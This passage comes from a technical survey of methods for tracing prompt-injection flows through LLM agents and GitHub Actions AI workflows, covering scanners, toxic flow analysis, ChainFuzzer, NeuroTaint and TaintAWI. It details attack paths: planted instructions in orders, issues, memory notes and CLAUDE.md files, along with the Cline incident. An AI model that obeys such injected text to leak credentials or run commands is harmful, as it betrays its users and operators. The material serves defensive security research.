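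*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies OpenClaw, the agent framework PRISM's developers tested their labels on. The paper's tool, ClawAudit, adds 47 rules to Semgrep and 30 queries to CodeQL. Many of them look for an operation that lacks a matching guard in the same function, such as code that builds a file path from outside input without checking that the path stays in the permitted folder.

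The researchers collected 446 published advisories for OpenClaw, wrote their rules from the 229 that appeared before April 2026, and tested them on the 217 that came later. The custom rules raised recall on the later advisories considerably:

| Scanner | Standard rules | With ClawAudit |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

These figures cover far more than injection paths. Authorization bypass is the most common class among the advisories, with 77 cases, while command injection has 30. The test also counts an advisory as detected if a scanner reports anything in a file that the developers changed to fix it, even if the finding is about a different problem.

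When the researchers scanned all of OpenClaw (16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files), each scanner produced more than 3,400 findings. They inspected 25 findings from each scanner and accepted three of each 25, a precision of 12%. They accepted a finding if the code matched the pattern that the rule described, whether or not anyone could exploit it. They spread the sample across the rules, and all six accepted findings came from narrow rules. None came from the rules that fired most often, so the precision across all the findings may be below 12%.

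Many of the false alarms arose because the rules use a variable's name as a proxy for whether an attacker controls it. In the support assistant, a rule that treats any variable called `query` as attacker-controlled would flag the fixed query in `nightly_sales`. If the shop renamed the parameter of `run_report` to `stmt`, the rule would miss the real path. Moving a guard into a helper function that the rule doesn't recognise can also cause a false alarm.

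Some flaws have no distinctive pattern in the code. For example, the check in AnyNode uses an incomplete list of forbidden values, which looks the same in the code as a complete one. ClawAudit detected only 37.5% of advisories about such flaws with Semgrep and 50% with CodeQL, even under the generous rule for counting detections.

Full taint tracking can also be slow. On the entire OpenClaw codebase, 21 of CodeQL's 104 standard security queries, including those for command injection and request forgery, each failed to finish within four hours. ClawAudit's own CodeQL queries finished in seconds or minutes. Pattern rules may therefore be the only check fast enough to run on every code change in a project of that size, with the slower analysis reserved for selected parts.

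### Why small benchmarks flatter a scanner

A benchmark written by a tool's own developers tends to contain the flaws they had in mind when they wrote the tool's rules. Agent Audit's benchmark grew along with the tool. The project's page, *Security linting for AI agents*, records an earlier version from February 2026 with 49 rules and 19 samples. The detection rates for that version correspond to 35 of 37 vulnerabilities for Agent Audit and 10 of 37 for Semgrep. The later version has 57 rules and five more vulnerabilities, all of which Agent Audit found and Semgrep missed.

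The published result for Bandit appears to be left over from the earlier version. Its 11 detections and 26 misses add up to 37, not 42. If Bandit found none of the new cases, its recall is 26.2% instead of the reported 29.7%. The difference is small, but the table compares the tools on different sets.

Small samples also give a scanner few chances to make mistakes. A short file written to demonstrate one flaw usually has the source and the sink close together, which suits a scanner that reads one function at a time. It also contains few harmless calls that could cause a false alarm, while real projects contain thousands. In a *Show HN* post about Agent Audit, its developer reported 617 findings from six popular agent repositories, 269 of them critical. Someone has to review those findings to learn how many are real flaws, and the 87% precision on the benchmark is a poor guide to that number.

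A team can learn more about a scanner's limits by changing code it knows to be vulnerable. For the support assistant, the team could start with a version of `run_report` that the scanner flags, then move the database call into a helper, rename the parameter and add a useless type check, rescanning after each change. Replacing the query with a constant should make the alert disappear. If it doesn't, the scanner is matching the sink rather than following the model's output.

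## Tracing flows across several tools, memory and sessions

An agent may call several tools between reading an attacker's text and doing harm. With its loop of tool calls written out, the support assistant looks like this:

```python
def handle_ticket(ticket):
    pages = search_help_pages(ticket.text)
    messages = [SUPPORT_PROMPT + ticket.text + pages]
    while True:
        reply = llm.choose_tool(messages, tools=TOOLS)
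        if reply.call is None:
            return reply.text
        result = TOOLS[reply.call.name](**reply.call.arguments)
        messages.append(result)
```

Suppose that a customer hides instructions in the delivery note of an order, then sends a ticket with an ordinary question about that order. The assistant might make these calls:

```
lookup_order(1182)         returns the order and its delivery note
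run_report("SELECT ...")   returns other customers' addresses
send_email(...)            sends the addresses to an outsider
```

The program appends each tool result to `messages`, and the model uses the whole list when it generates the next call. No line of the program passes the order to `run_report` or the report to `send_email`. An analyser that assumes anything in the model's input can flow into its output finds this path, along with a path from every other result to every later argument.

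Stored memory can also split a path between two runs. Suppose the shop adds two tools, `save_note` and `read_notes`, so that the assistant can remember problems it has dealt with. On Monday it summarises the attacker's order in a note, including the hidden instructions. On Thursday another customer asks a similar question, and the assistant reads the note. The log of Thursday's run contains the note, in the assistant's own words, but not the attacker's order. To connect the runs, an analyst has to find out which note the assistant read on Thursday and which run wrote it.

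### Toxic flow analysis

An agent with 20 tools has 8,000 possible sequences of three calls (20 × 20 × 20). Invariant Labs (2025), a security research group that Snyk had just acquired, argues that a review has to consider every possible set of tools, since the agent may combine them in any way. Twenty tools form more than a million sets. The group's method, *toxic flow analysis*, reduces the number by labelling each tool with what an attacker could use it for. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines the labels, which would apply to the support assistant as follows:

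| Label | What the tool does | In the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Returns text that an attacker may have written | `lookup_order`, `run_report` |
| Private data | Gives the agent private information | `lookup_order`, `run_report` |
| Public sink | Can send information to an attacker | `send_email` |
| Destructive | Can do irreversible damage | `run_report`, if the database account may delete records |

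A *data leak flow* combines untrusted content, private data and a public sink, a combination that security writers call the "lethal trifecta". If 4 of the 20 tools read untrusted content, another 5 read private data and another 3 can send data out, there are 60 combinations to review (4 × 5 × 3), and the other 8 tools can be left out of the search. The tools in each combination can run in more than one order. The leak can happen even if the agent reads the private data before the attacker's text, because the data stays in `messages` and a later call can still send it out.

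A *destructive flow* needs only untrusted content and a destructive tool, such as one that deletes files or sends money. If two of the 20 tools were destructive, the analyst would have eight more pairs to review.

A tool can have several labels, so a few tools can be enough for a leak. In the support assistant, `lookup_order` returns both the planted note and a customer's details, and `send_email` can then pass the details on.

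Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) summarises the analysis in two steps. The first step builds a graph of the sequences in which the agent might use its tools, and records properties such as how far to trust each tool's output and how sensitive its data is. The graph can include data from production runs as well as the agent's configuration. The second step identifies the sequences that would break security and scores them. Neither announcement gives a formula for the score, so an analyst should not give much weight to small differences between findings.

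Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) applies the labels to an attack that Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs had published. The attacker emails a company's support address, which creates a ticket in Jira, a work-tracking system. A developer then asks Cursor, an AI code editor, to deal with the ticket. The agent reads the ticket (untrusted content), finds credentials on the developer's disk (private data) and sends them out in a web request (public sink). The injected text referred to the credentials by a harmless name, so an instruction not to look for secrets might not have stopped the agent. Toxic flow analysis doesn't depend on an attack's wording, because the three tools make the leak possible whatever the ticket says.

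### How Agent Scan assigns labels

Invariant Labs first released the analysis in a scanner, MCP-scan. Snyk offers its successor, Agent Scan, for checking the agents installed on a computer. Agent Scan reads the agents' configuration files, connects to their MCP servers and retrieves the tool descriptions. It then sends the tools' names and descriptions to Snyk for analysis. To retrieve descriptions from a local server, the scanner must start the server by running the command in the configuration file, so Snyk recommends scanning in a sandbox when the configuration comes from a stranger.

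In 2025, Snyk Labs described using AI classifiers to label the tools. A classifier that relies on a tool's description can mislabel the tool if the description is incomplete. For example, "Returns an order by its number" suggests private data but doesn't mention that customers write part of the order. A classifier could therefore miss that `lookup_order` returns untrusted content, and the attack through the delivery note would be missing from the results.

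The list of tools may also be incomplete. Until 20 August 2025, MCP-scan covered only the MCP servers that a user had added, so it would have missed the Jira attack, which used tools built into Cursor. A list of the support assistant's tools leaves out two of its untrusted inputs, the ticket and the help pages, because ordinary code adds them to the prompt.

A reported flow means that the agent has the tools for an attack, but the attack might still fail because the model doesn't follow the injected instructions or the application asks a person to approve each email. A flow might also end in a tool that only looks like a public sink, such as `email_me_a_copy` from the earlier inventory, which can only email the logged-in user. The analysis treats each tool as a unit, so an analyst needs other methods to trace flows inside one MCP server.

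Some harm fits neither type of flow. A poisoned help page could make the assistant tell customers that the shop gives no refunds, which requires no private data or destructive tool. It could also make the assistant send customers a fraudulent payment request using only `send_email`. The analysis would report that attack only if the classifier classified sending an email as destructive.

*Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), by the consultancy Thoughtworks, gave the method the cautious rating "Assess" and described it as a way to find potentially unsafe paths for further investigation. In April 2026, Thoughtworks kept the rating but strongly encouraged teams that work with agents to use the method. It extended this advice to *agent skills*, which are packaged instructions that an agent can load, because its teams had seen similar risks there.

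### Extracting tool chains from code

If the source code of the tools is available, an analyst can check whether data from one tool could actually fit into the next. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, automate this check and then run the agent to test the results. Their program, ChainFuzzer, extracts chains of tools in four steps:

1. Search each tool's code for calls that run commands or code, send web requests, execute SQL or render templates.
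2. Keep the tool as a sink only if its inputs can influence the arguments of such a call.
3. Work backwards from each sink and add tools that could supply its input.
4. Have a language model discard chains that make no sense as part of a realistic task.

The third step covers two kinds of link between tools. In a direct link, one tool returns a field that fits a parameter of the next. For example, a search tool returns a `url` and a download tool takes one. In an indirect link, one tool stores something in a file or database, and another later reads or executes it. The paper's main example uses both kinds. A user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug, and the agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Although each action is reasonable for the task, the agent ends up running code written by a stranger.

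The indirect rule would connect `save_note` to `read_notes`, a link that Thursday's log doesn't show. But `send_email` would not count as a sink, because the list of dangerous calls has none for sending mail. The last step could also discard a real attack path, as AgentRaft's filter could.

ChainFuzzer tested 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total, or about 50 each. Fifty tools allow 125,000 sequences of three calls, but ChainFuzzer extracted an average of only 119 chains per application. In a manual check of 200 chains, 714 of the 740 links were real, and 183 chains had only real links. This is good precision, but the check doesn't measure how many real chains ChainFuzzer missed.

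### Driving the agent along a chain

A chain in the code doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. The model may choose another tool, skip a step or pass on the wrong value. ChainFuzzer therefore writes a prompt for each chain and repairs it using recorded runs:

1. A language model writes a request that asks for the steps in order.
2. ChainFuzzer runs the agent and records its tool calls.
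3. A language model compares the record with the intended chain and identifies what went wrong, such as a missing file.
4. It edits the part of the prompt that caused the failure, and ChainFuzzer runs the agent again.
5. ChainFuzzer accepts the prompt when the agent completes the chain five times in a row.

On the sample of 200 chains, the first-draft prompts led the agent through the whole chain in 27% of runs, compared with 95% for the repaired prompts. Across all the applications, ChainFuzzer produced stable prompts for 2,213 of 2,388 chains.

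ChainFuzzer then places a test input at the start of the chain, either in the user's message or in content that a tool reads, and checks what happens at the sink. If the model refuses the input, ChainFuzzer tries variants. Without them, it would have confirmed 132 vulnerabilities instead of 365.

| Sink | From a malicious user | From untrusted content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 82 | 39 | 121 |
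| Web requests (SSRF) | 44 | 53 | 97 |
| Program code | 53 | 26 | 79 |
| SQL queries | 29 | 16 | 45 |
| Templates | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| Total | 225 | 140 | 365 |

The vulnerabilities affected 19 of the 20 applications, and exploiting 302 of the vulnerabilities (83%) required more than one tool. A review that tested each tool separately would have missed those 302. The whole test took 68 hours and about 121 million tokens, so a team could realistically repeat it for a single application before a major release.

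The 225 findings in which the user is malicious matter most for hosted agents, where the user doesn't own the machine that runs the commands. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer could usually type the same command directly.

The other 140 findings are indirect injections, but ChainFuzzer's prompt leads the agent through the steps. The test therefore shows that hostile content reaches the sink if the agent follows the chain, but not that the content could make the agent start the chain or that a normal request would. ChainFuzzer may also put the test input directly into a tool's result, so the analyst still has to check whether an outsider can put content in that result.

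ChainFuzzer's check at the sink is more lenient for commands than for program code. It counts a command finding when the test input influences the arguments of a call that runs a command, but for program code it also looks for an effect. A tool built to run commands will easily meet the condition for commands, even if it runs them in a sandbox.

Without prompt repair, ChainFuzzer confirmed only 96 vulnerabilities, so many of the chains may be rare in normal use. However, an attacker who can retry could also revise a failed prompt. An analyst can use the success rate of the initial prompts, before any repair, to judge which chains are easiest to trigger.

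### Trust labels at run time

A third approach labels data while the agent is working. The application marks each item as trusted or untrusted when it arrives, and each model output takes the label of the least trusted item in its context. Before a tool runs, a policy checks the label of the call. The rule for the context after a tool returns a result is short:

```
label(context + result) = untrusted   if either part is untrusted
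                          trusted     otherwise
```

The label can't return to trusted while the conversation keeps its earlier messages. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to find yesterday's best-selling products and email the list to the manager. The policy forbids sending email from an untrusted context.

| Step | What enters the context | Label of the context |
|---|---|---|
| Staff request | The question and the manager's address | Trusted |
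| `run_report` | Product names, sales figures and customer reviews | Untrusted |
| `send_email` | Nothing, because the policy blocks the call | Untrusted |

The manager's address came from the staff member, but it now has the same label as the reviews. When the context starts with a customer's ticket, it is untrusted before the first tool call, so the assistant could never send an email. This is the most extreme form of label creep. A developer who wants a working assistant will probably weaken the policy until it no longer stops attacks.

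Fides and CaMeL, two systems from 2025, reduce the problem by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model. Fides can store a tool's result in a variable and show the planning model only the variable's name. In CaMeL, one model writes a small program from the user's request, and a second model with no tools extracts values from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and tracks a label for each value. In the staff example, only the report would be untrusted, not the address, so a policy could allow the email.

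This works when a trusted person makes the request. In the support assistant, the customer's ticket is the request, so hiding it would leave the planning model with nothing to plan from. The shop could have the second model reduce each ticket to a category and an order number, but the assistant could then handle only requests that fit this form.

Another option is to keep low-trust text out. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a setting that limits an agent to content above a chosen level of trust. A team that sorts issues from known contributors can use this setting, but a help desk can't, because it has to read messages from strangers.

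### Following influence through recorded runs

After a run, an auditor can compare the text the agent read with the calls it made. This can report fewer paths than labeling the whole context would. Cai, Wen and colleagues built NeuroTaint (*Ghost in the Agent*, 2026), a tool that can connect text to a call even when the text has changed along the way or only influenced a decision.

NeuroTaint builds a graph of the tool calls and records which sources could have contributed to each one. When a call reaches a sink, it applies these checks to the connected sources:

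1. Look in the sink's arguments for a random marker that NeuroTaint added to the source text.
2. Measure how much wording the source and the arguments share.
3. Compare their meaning with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.
4. Compare the arguments with short pieces of the source, so that one hostile sentence in a long page still stands out.
5. If all of these fail, ask a language model whether the agent would have made the same call without the source.

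All the checks except the first work on old logs. The first doesn't because the marker has to be in the text before the model reads it.

In one of the paper's examples, a web page contains instructions for a research agent to reword a confidential patient note and include it in its report. The report gives the patient's diagnosis and treatment without copying a sentence from the note, but the comparison of meanings still links the two.

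The last check tests whether a source influenced the agent's decision to call a tool. NeuroTaint replaces the source with neutral text, such as a message that the search found nothing, and gives a language model both versions of the history. If the model predicts that the agent would not have made the call after reading the neutral text, NeuroTaint reports an influence. In the paper's example, a poisoned search result makes an agent upload its findings to an outside address. A text search would probably find this flow too, because the address appears in both the search result and the tool call. The earlier subscription tool is a better example of where this check helps, because `cancel_subscription()` has no arguments to compare.

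The language model predicts the answer from the log, and NeuroTaint does not run the agent again to check it. NeuroTaint also replaces only one source at a time. If two help pages contain the same hidden instruction, replacing either one leaves the other in place. The model may then correctly predict both times that the agent would still make the call, and NeuroTaint would miss the flow. An analyst can avoid this by first replacing all the untrusted sources together.

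NeuroTaint saves labels with the text in stored memory and restores them when the agent reads that text again. In another example, an agent stores a confidential sales forecast and uses it in a report three days later. The restored label connects the report to the original document. In the shop, this would link Thursday's email to Monday's note. The method would not work for text that another program wrote to the database, such as a delivery note from the checkout page, because that program saves no labels. The analyst has to treat such records as new untrusted sources.

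### The test on 400 scenarios

Cai and colleagues wrote 400 test scenarios for 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contain a flow from source to sink. They compared NeuroTaint with one baseline, Fides, which they treated as a detector that reports a flow when a path exists between a source and a sink.

| Scenarios | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by Fides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: paraphrased over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
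| Flow: across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Flow: influence on a decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Flow: other | 88 | 87 | 55 |
| No flow: source and sink share a topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| No flow: other | 186 | 2 | 97 |

NeuroTaint's precision was 92.1% and its recall 93.5%, for an F1 of 92.8%, compared with 52.2% for Fides. NeuroTaint's advantage was clearest across sessions, where it had saved its labels and Fides had none left. Fides also raised 106 false alarms, which shows how often a source and a sink occur in the same run without a flow between them.

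The comparison is less fair to Fides than it looks. Fides flagged nothing in the 80 scenarios for Google ADK, AgentScope, browser-use and Skyvern, so the researchers' version may not have worked with those frameworks. A tool that flagged all 400 scenarios would have scored 66.7%, well above Fides. Fides is also designed to block actions during a run, and this test doesn't measure how well it does that. On InjecAgent, a benchmark by other researchers that labels unsafe actions instead of flows, both tools scored above 99%.

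NeuroTaint's false alarms are a bigger concern for users. It flagged all 14 scenarios in which the source and the sink shared a topic but no information passed between them. An assistant that answers questions from help pages will produce many such runs, because a reply about delivery times resembles a page about delivery times whether or not the model used the page, so precision on real logs could be much lower than 92.1%.

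NeuroTaint's recall is also hard to interpret for agents using models other than GPT-4.1 mini, the model in the main test. Recall fell to 54.7% with Claude Opus 4.6, but that stronger model probably ignored many of the attacks. The researchers labelled each scenario by its intended outcome, so a run in which the attack failed still counts as a missed flow.

NeuroTaint reports flows but doesn't classify them as harmful or harmless. Cai and colleagues passed its 203 reports to a second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to decide whether each action was unsafe. The model accepted 179 of the 187 real flows and rejected all 16 false alarms. But its prompt included the scenario's identifier and the type of flow, which may have helped it recognise the harmless cases. Teams that add such a reviewer should test it on their own logs without these hints.

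## Tracing flows through automated repository workflows

The steps between a stranger's text and a privileged action may be outside the program's code. Suppose the shop keeps the support assistant in a public GitHub repository, where anyone with an account can open an *issue*, such as a bug report. Many projects now use AI steps to sort new issues or review proposed changes. Configuration files connect these steps, so an analyser that reads only the Python code finds neither the model call nor the command that follows it.

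### Reading a workflow file

GitHub Actions takes its instructions from *workflows*, which are YAML files in the repository's `.github/workflows` folder. This one has an agent label each new issue:

```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: write
jobs:
  sort:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: anthropics/claude-code-action@v1
        with:
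          prompt: |
            Choose a label for this issue and apply it.
            ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
            ${{ github.event.issue.body }}
          claude_args: --allowedTools "Bash(gh issue edit:*)"
          allowed_non_write_users: "*"
          github_token: ${{ secrets.GITHUB_TOKEN }}
          anthropic_api_key: ${{ secrets.ANTHROPIC_API_KEY }}
```

The `on` block sets the *trigger*, the event that starts the workflow. GitHub then starts a *job* on a machine called a runner, which carries out the job's *steps* in order. A step either runs a shell command, written after `run`, or uses an *action*, a packaged program that workflows can share. The step above uses Anthropic's Claude Code action and lets the model run one command, `gh issue edit`.

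Before a step runs, GitHub replaces each expression between `${{` and `}}` with its value. `github.event` holds data about the event, including the title and body written by the issue's author. `GITHUB_TOKEN` is a credential for the repository, and the `permissions` block limits it to reading code and changing issues. The Claude Code action normally runs only for people with write access to the repository, but `allowed_non_write_users: "*"` lets it run for everyone.

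A step can also publish a *step output* for later steps to read, and one job can pass outputs to another. These references connect the steps much as arguments and return values connect functions.

### Prompt to agent and prompt to script

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of path. In one, the *prompt-to-agent* path, a stranger's text reaches the prompt of an agent, which can act on it with its tools. The labelling workflow contains such a path, from the issue's title and body to `prompt`.

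An agent with only a few narrow tools can still do harm. *PromptPwnd* (Daelman) describes a test of the workflow that Google used to sort issues for its Gemini CLI coding agent. The researchers ran the test on a private copy of the repository with test credentials. The agent could run only `echo` and three commands for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. Instructions hidden in an issue made it copy its access keys into the issue's text, where anyone could have read them if the repository had been public. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the researchers' report.

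In a *prompt-to-script* path, the stranger's text influences the model's output, and a later step uses that output. The model needs no tools of its own. These steps come from a shortened version of a GitHub template for summarising new issues:

```yaml
    steps:
      - id: summary
        uses: actions/ai-inference@v1
        with:
          prompt: |
            Summarize this issue in one sentence.
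            ${{ github.event.issue.body }}
      - run: gh issue comment "$NUMBER" --body '${{ steps.summary.outputs.response }}'
        env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ secrets.GITHUB_TOKEN }}
          NUMBER: ${{ github.event.issue.number }}
```

The first step only returns text, but GitHub inserts that text into the command before the shell parses it. A single quotation mark in the summary can therefore end the quoted string, and the shell treats the rest as commands. In late February 2026, GitHub changed the template to pass the summary through an environment variable and write `--body "$RESPONSE"`. An attacker can still influence the wording of the comment, but the summary can no longer add a command.

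### How TaintAWI builds the graph

TaintAWI, the tool that Wang and colleagues built to find both kinds of path, works in four stages:

1. A language model reads each action's metadata and documentation. It records whether the action runs an agent, which inputs become prompts, which outputs contain the model's text, and which settings limit who can start it.
2. A parser turns each workflow file into structured records of its triggers, permissions, jobs, steps and conditions.
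3. TaintAWI builds a dependency graph from these records. It resolves references such as `steps.summary.outputs.response` and follows simple assignments inside shell and JavaScript steps.
4. It propagates taint from event data through the graph, then discards paths that an effective guard blocks.

For the first stage, the researchers collected 1,035 actions and analysed the 1,033 that had usable metadata. Of these, 160 run agents, 572 call a model without giving it tools, and 301 do not use a language model. While 453 actions accept a prompt, only 21 have a setting that limits who can start them. Two researchers checked 100 of the inferred records and agreed with 95.9% of the fields. They also reviewed the most widely used actions by hand.

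In the summarising workflow, the graph contains this path:

```
github.event.issue.body
    -> prompt              input of ai-inference
    -> response            output of ai-inference
    -> gh issue comment    shell command
```

The first and last edges come from expressions in the workflow file. The middle edge comes from the specification of `ai-inference`. For an action `A`, the detection rules are:

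```
Prompt to agent:   A runs an agent, and a prompt input of A is tainted

Prompt to script:  a prompt input of A is tainted
                   -> every output of A that holds model text is tainted
                   -> one of these outputs reaches a sensitive operation
```

### The scan of 13,392 workflows

Wang and colleagues ran TaintAWI on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories, which took about 12 minutes. It flagged 519 workflows (3.9%). The researchers reviewed every report by hand and accepted 496, a precision of 95.6%. Of these, 103 contain a prompt-to-agent path, 419 contain a prompt-to-script path, and 26 contain both. The attacker's text could enter through an issue's title or body in 429 cases.

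The most affected actions are not the most popular ones:

| Action | Workflows using it | Confirmed cases | Setting that limits who can start it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ai-inference` | 795 | 393 | No |
| `run-gemini-cli` | 244 | 31 | No |
| `claude-code-base-action` | 227 | 20 | No |
| `codex-action` | 492 | 14 | Yes |
| `claude-code-action` | 5,212 | 13 | Yes |

About half of the workflows that use `ai-inference` are confirmed cases, compared with one in 400 for `claude-code-action`. Default access limits probably explain much of this difference. Copying also matters, since 93 of the flagged workflows reused GitHub's old template for summarising issues.

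Of the 496 cases, 343 were previously unknown. The researchers prioritised 187 of them for disclosure. They sent full reports for 85 and asked for a private channel in the other 102, where the repository offered none. Maintainers responded in 26 cases. When the paper was written, they had fixed 21, accepted three and only acknowledged the other two.

The 95.6% measures whether attacker-controlled text can reach the sink, not how often a model would obey it, because Wang and colleagues describe a manual review rather than live attacks. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models obey such text by running real workflows in temporary repositories, with instructions placed in issues and pull requests. It ran each attack five times. Leaving aside attacks that only run up costs, every attack failed on the Claude models, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both attacks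 tested on GPT-4o mini worked, as did one of four on each of two Gemini Flash models. But an attack that failed all five times could still have a true success rate of up to 43%.

The number of cases TaintAWI missed is harder to estimate. CodeQL, with TaintAWI's list of agent prompts added as sinks, covered only 76 of the 496 cases, and three other scanners did about as well. This comparison favours TaintAWI because all 496 cases came from its own reports, so the researchers also reviewed 400 alerts that only the other scanners had raised, and found 13 real cases. At that rate, the remaining alerts would contain dozens more. None of the four scanners follows a model's output into a script, so the sample gives little evidence of how many prompt-to-script paths TaintAWI missed.

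### Treating every output as tainted

TaintAWI cautiously assumes that a model call's output is tainted whenever its input is. Without this rule, the tool finds only 103 of the 496 cases and no prompt-to-script paths.

The rule can cause a false alarm when later code restricts the output. If the shop's script accepts only `bug`, `question` or `delivery` as the model's answer, the worst result is a wrong label. TaintAWI would probably still treat the answer as tainted, because its list of guards contains only checks on who can start the workflow. It may also taint outputs that the model didn't write. Its specification for one Copilot action marks `logs-path` as model-derived, although the action probably chooses that path itself.

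A reported flow can still be a real injection path when the workflow checks only part of the model's output. Google published an example workflow for sorting issues in which the model returned an issue number and a set of labels. The script checked the labels but not the number, so text in one issue could change the labels on another. Wang and colleagues reported this path, and Google updated the example.

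The rule also misses a flow when the specification omits an output. If a new action writes the model's answer to a file that the action's metadata doesn't list, taint tracking stops at the prompt. For an action that only calls a model, TaintAWI would then report nothing.

### When a condition on the sender is a guard

TaintAWI finds tainted paths in 881 workflows before it checks for guards. It then rules out 362 of them because a setting or condition prevents strangers from starting the AI step. In 335 of those workflows, the protection comes at least partly from a setting of the action itself.

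Some false alarms come from checks that TaintAWI doesn't recognise. For example, a workflow might look up the author's permissions in a shell script and stop if the author is a stranger. TaintAWI mainly examines action settings, triggers and `if` conditions, so it could report this path even though no stranger can use it.

The opposite error is more serious, because the person who starts a workflow need not have written the text it reads:

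```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [labeled]
jobs:
  sort:
    if: github.event.sender.login == 'shop-maintainer'
```

When the maintainer labels a stranger's issue, the condition is true, but `github.event.issue.body` still contains the stranger's text. TaintAWI counts sender conditions and trusted labels as guards, so it could dismiss this path. The condition helps only if the maintainer reads the text first and notices any hidden instructions. A check on `author_association`, the issue author's relationship to the repository, is a better guard because it depends on who wrote the body, but it doesn't cover comments that other people add later.

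The permission check and the text can also come at different times. The Claude Code action checks whether the person who applies a label has write access, and it ignores comments that people add or edit after the trigger. Sood reports in *Claude Code Action Bug* that version 1.0.185 tied these two controls to different events. Someone with GitHub's triage role, who can manage issues but not change code, could therefore insert text into a run that had write access. Anthropic rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10.

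The check can also be faulty. GMO Flatt Security found a way around `checkWritePermissions`, the function that enforces the action's default limit. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an attacker needed only to open one issue, and that Anthropic fixed the main flaw within four days of the January report. A workflow that still uses an old version can look guarded in the graph but be vulnerable, so the analyst should record the action's version along with its settings.

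### Text that arrives outside the event data

Wang and colleagues advise developers to pass only the issue number to an agent and let it fetch the text with a restricted command. This removes the edge from the issue's body to the prompt, so TaintAWI would no longer report that path, but the agent still reads the untrusted text. In Daelman's tests of the Claude Code action with the limit on users removed, an attacker could almost always obtain a privileged token, even when the agent fetched the text itself. Microsoft (2026) also found that the action could expose a workflow's secrets while processing untrusted content.

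Pull requests are another source. Coding agents load files such as `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` and `GEMINI.md` and treat them as instructions from the repository's owner. If a workflow copies a pull request's files to the runner before the agent starts, the author of the pull request can supply those instructions, even if the prompt in the workflow file is entirely fixed.

Isbarov and colleagues tried two attacks of this kind on nine models. Both worked on seven, including several that had resisted instructions in the pull request's text, and both failed on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. TaintAWI's published sources are event fields, branch names and commit messages, so it would probably miss these paths. An analyst can add an edge from any step that checks out a pull request to every agent that later runs in the same folder.

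### The Cline incident

Cline, an open-source coding tool, added an AI workflow for sorting issues on 21 December 2025. Security researcher Adnan Khan found that the workflow put the issue's title into the prompt of the Claude Code action, let anyone start the action and gave the agent a shell. His account, *Clinejection*, describes tests on a copy of the repository. In every attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 followed a title that told it to install a package, and the package ran his code. Isbarov and colleagues' failed attacks on other Claude models are therefore weak evidence that such a workflow is safe.

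This path could lead to the credentials for publishing Cline, even though the workflow's token could only read code and change issues, not alter the repository. Workflows in one repository can share a cache of stored files, and Cline's nightly release workflow loaded program libraries from it. Code running in the sorting job could replace those libraries, and the release workflow would then run the replacements with access to the credentials.

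TaintAWI's rules cover the first part of this path, from the issue title to the agent. They don't cover the second part, because neither workflow declares an output that the other reads, and Wang and colleagues leave cache poisoning out of scope. To judge how serious such a finding is, an analyst also has to check what the job can write and which other workflows read it.

Rizwan (2026) gives Cline's account in *Post-mortem*. Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, but Cline acted only after he published it on 9 February. The team removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, a public package registry. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw, the agent framework. Cline found no other change in that version, which stayed current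 for about eight hours.

Rizwan attributes the token theft to the sorting workflow. Khan, who had seen signs of tampering in nightly runs from 31 January to 3 February, considers the sorting workflow the most obvious entry point but could not confirm that the attacker used it.

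## Sorting the findings and confirming them by execution

The scans described so far produce lists of possible paths, some with thousands of entries. An analyst has to decide which paths to examine first, then run the application to find out which of them work. Both steps are easier if each finding includes a clear claim.

### Three claims about one line of code

Suppose that a scanner flags the line of `run_report` that executes SQL. The finding could support any of these claims:

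| Claim | For `run_report` | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A sensitive operation exists | The function executes SQL | The line of code |
| Data that an attacker influences may reach it | Text in a ticket can shape the query through the model | A path from the source through the model call to the argument |
| An attacker can exploit it as deployed | A customer's ticket makes the assistant read other people's orders | A test with the permissions, guards and settings used in production |

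Cui separates nearly the same three levels, and AgentSecGraph collects evidence for the first two. In its graphs, a `may_guard` edge means only that the code contains something that looks like a guard, such as a list of permitted values, so the reviewer still has to judge whether the guard works.

Cui's preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, reports these totals for 67 repositories:

| Evidence | Operations | Share |
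|---|---|---|
| Sensitive operation | 23,866 | 100% |
| A recognised source may reach it | 9,821 | 41% |
| A possible guard is visible | 3,075 | 13% |

Some of the other 87% in the last row may still be protected, because AgentSecGraph looks for guards in the source code and some guards are elsewhere, such as a database account that can only read. The scan recovered no evidence about privileges. The share with a recognised source varies widely, from 84% of file writes to 11% of calls to external tools. Models often supply the arguments of external tools, so the 11% probably reflects the limits of the analysis more than the safety of those calls.

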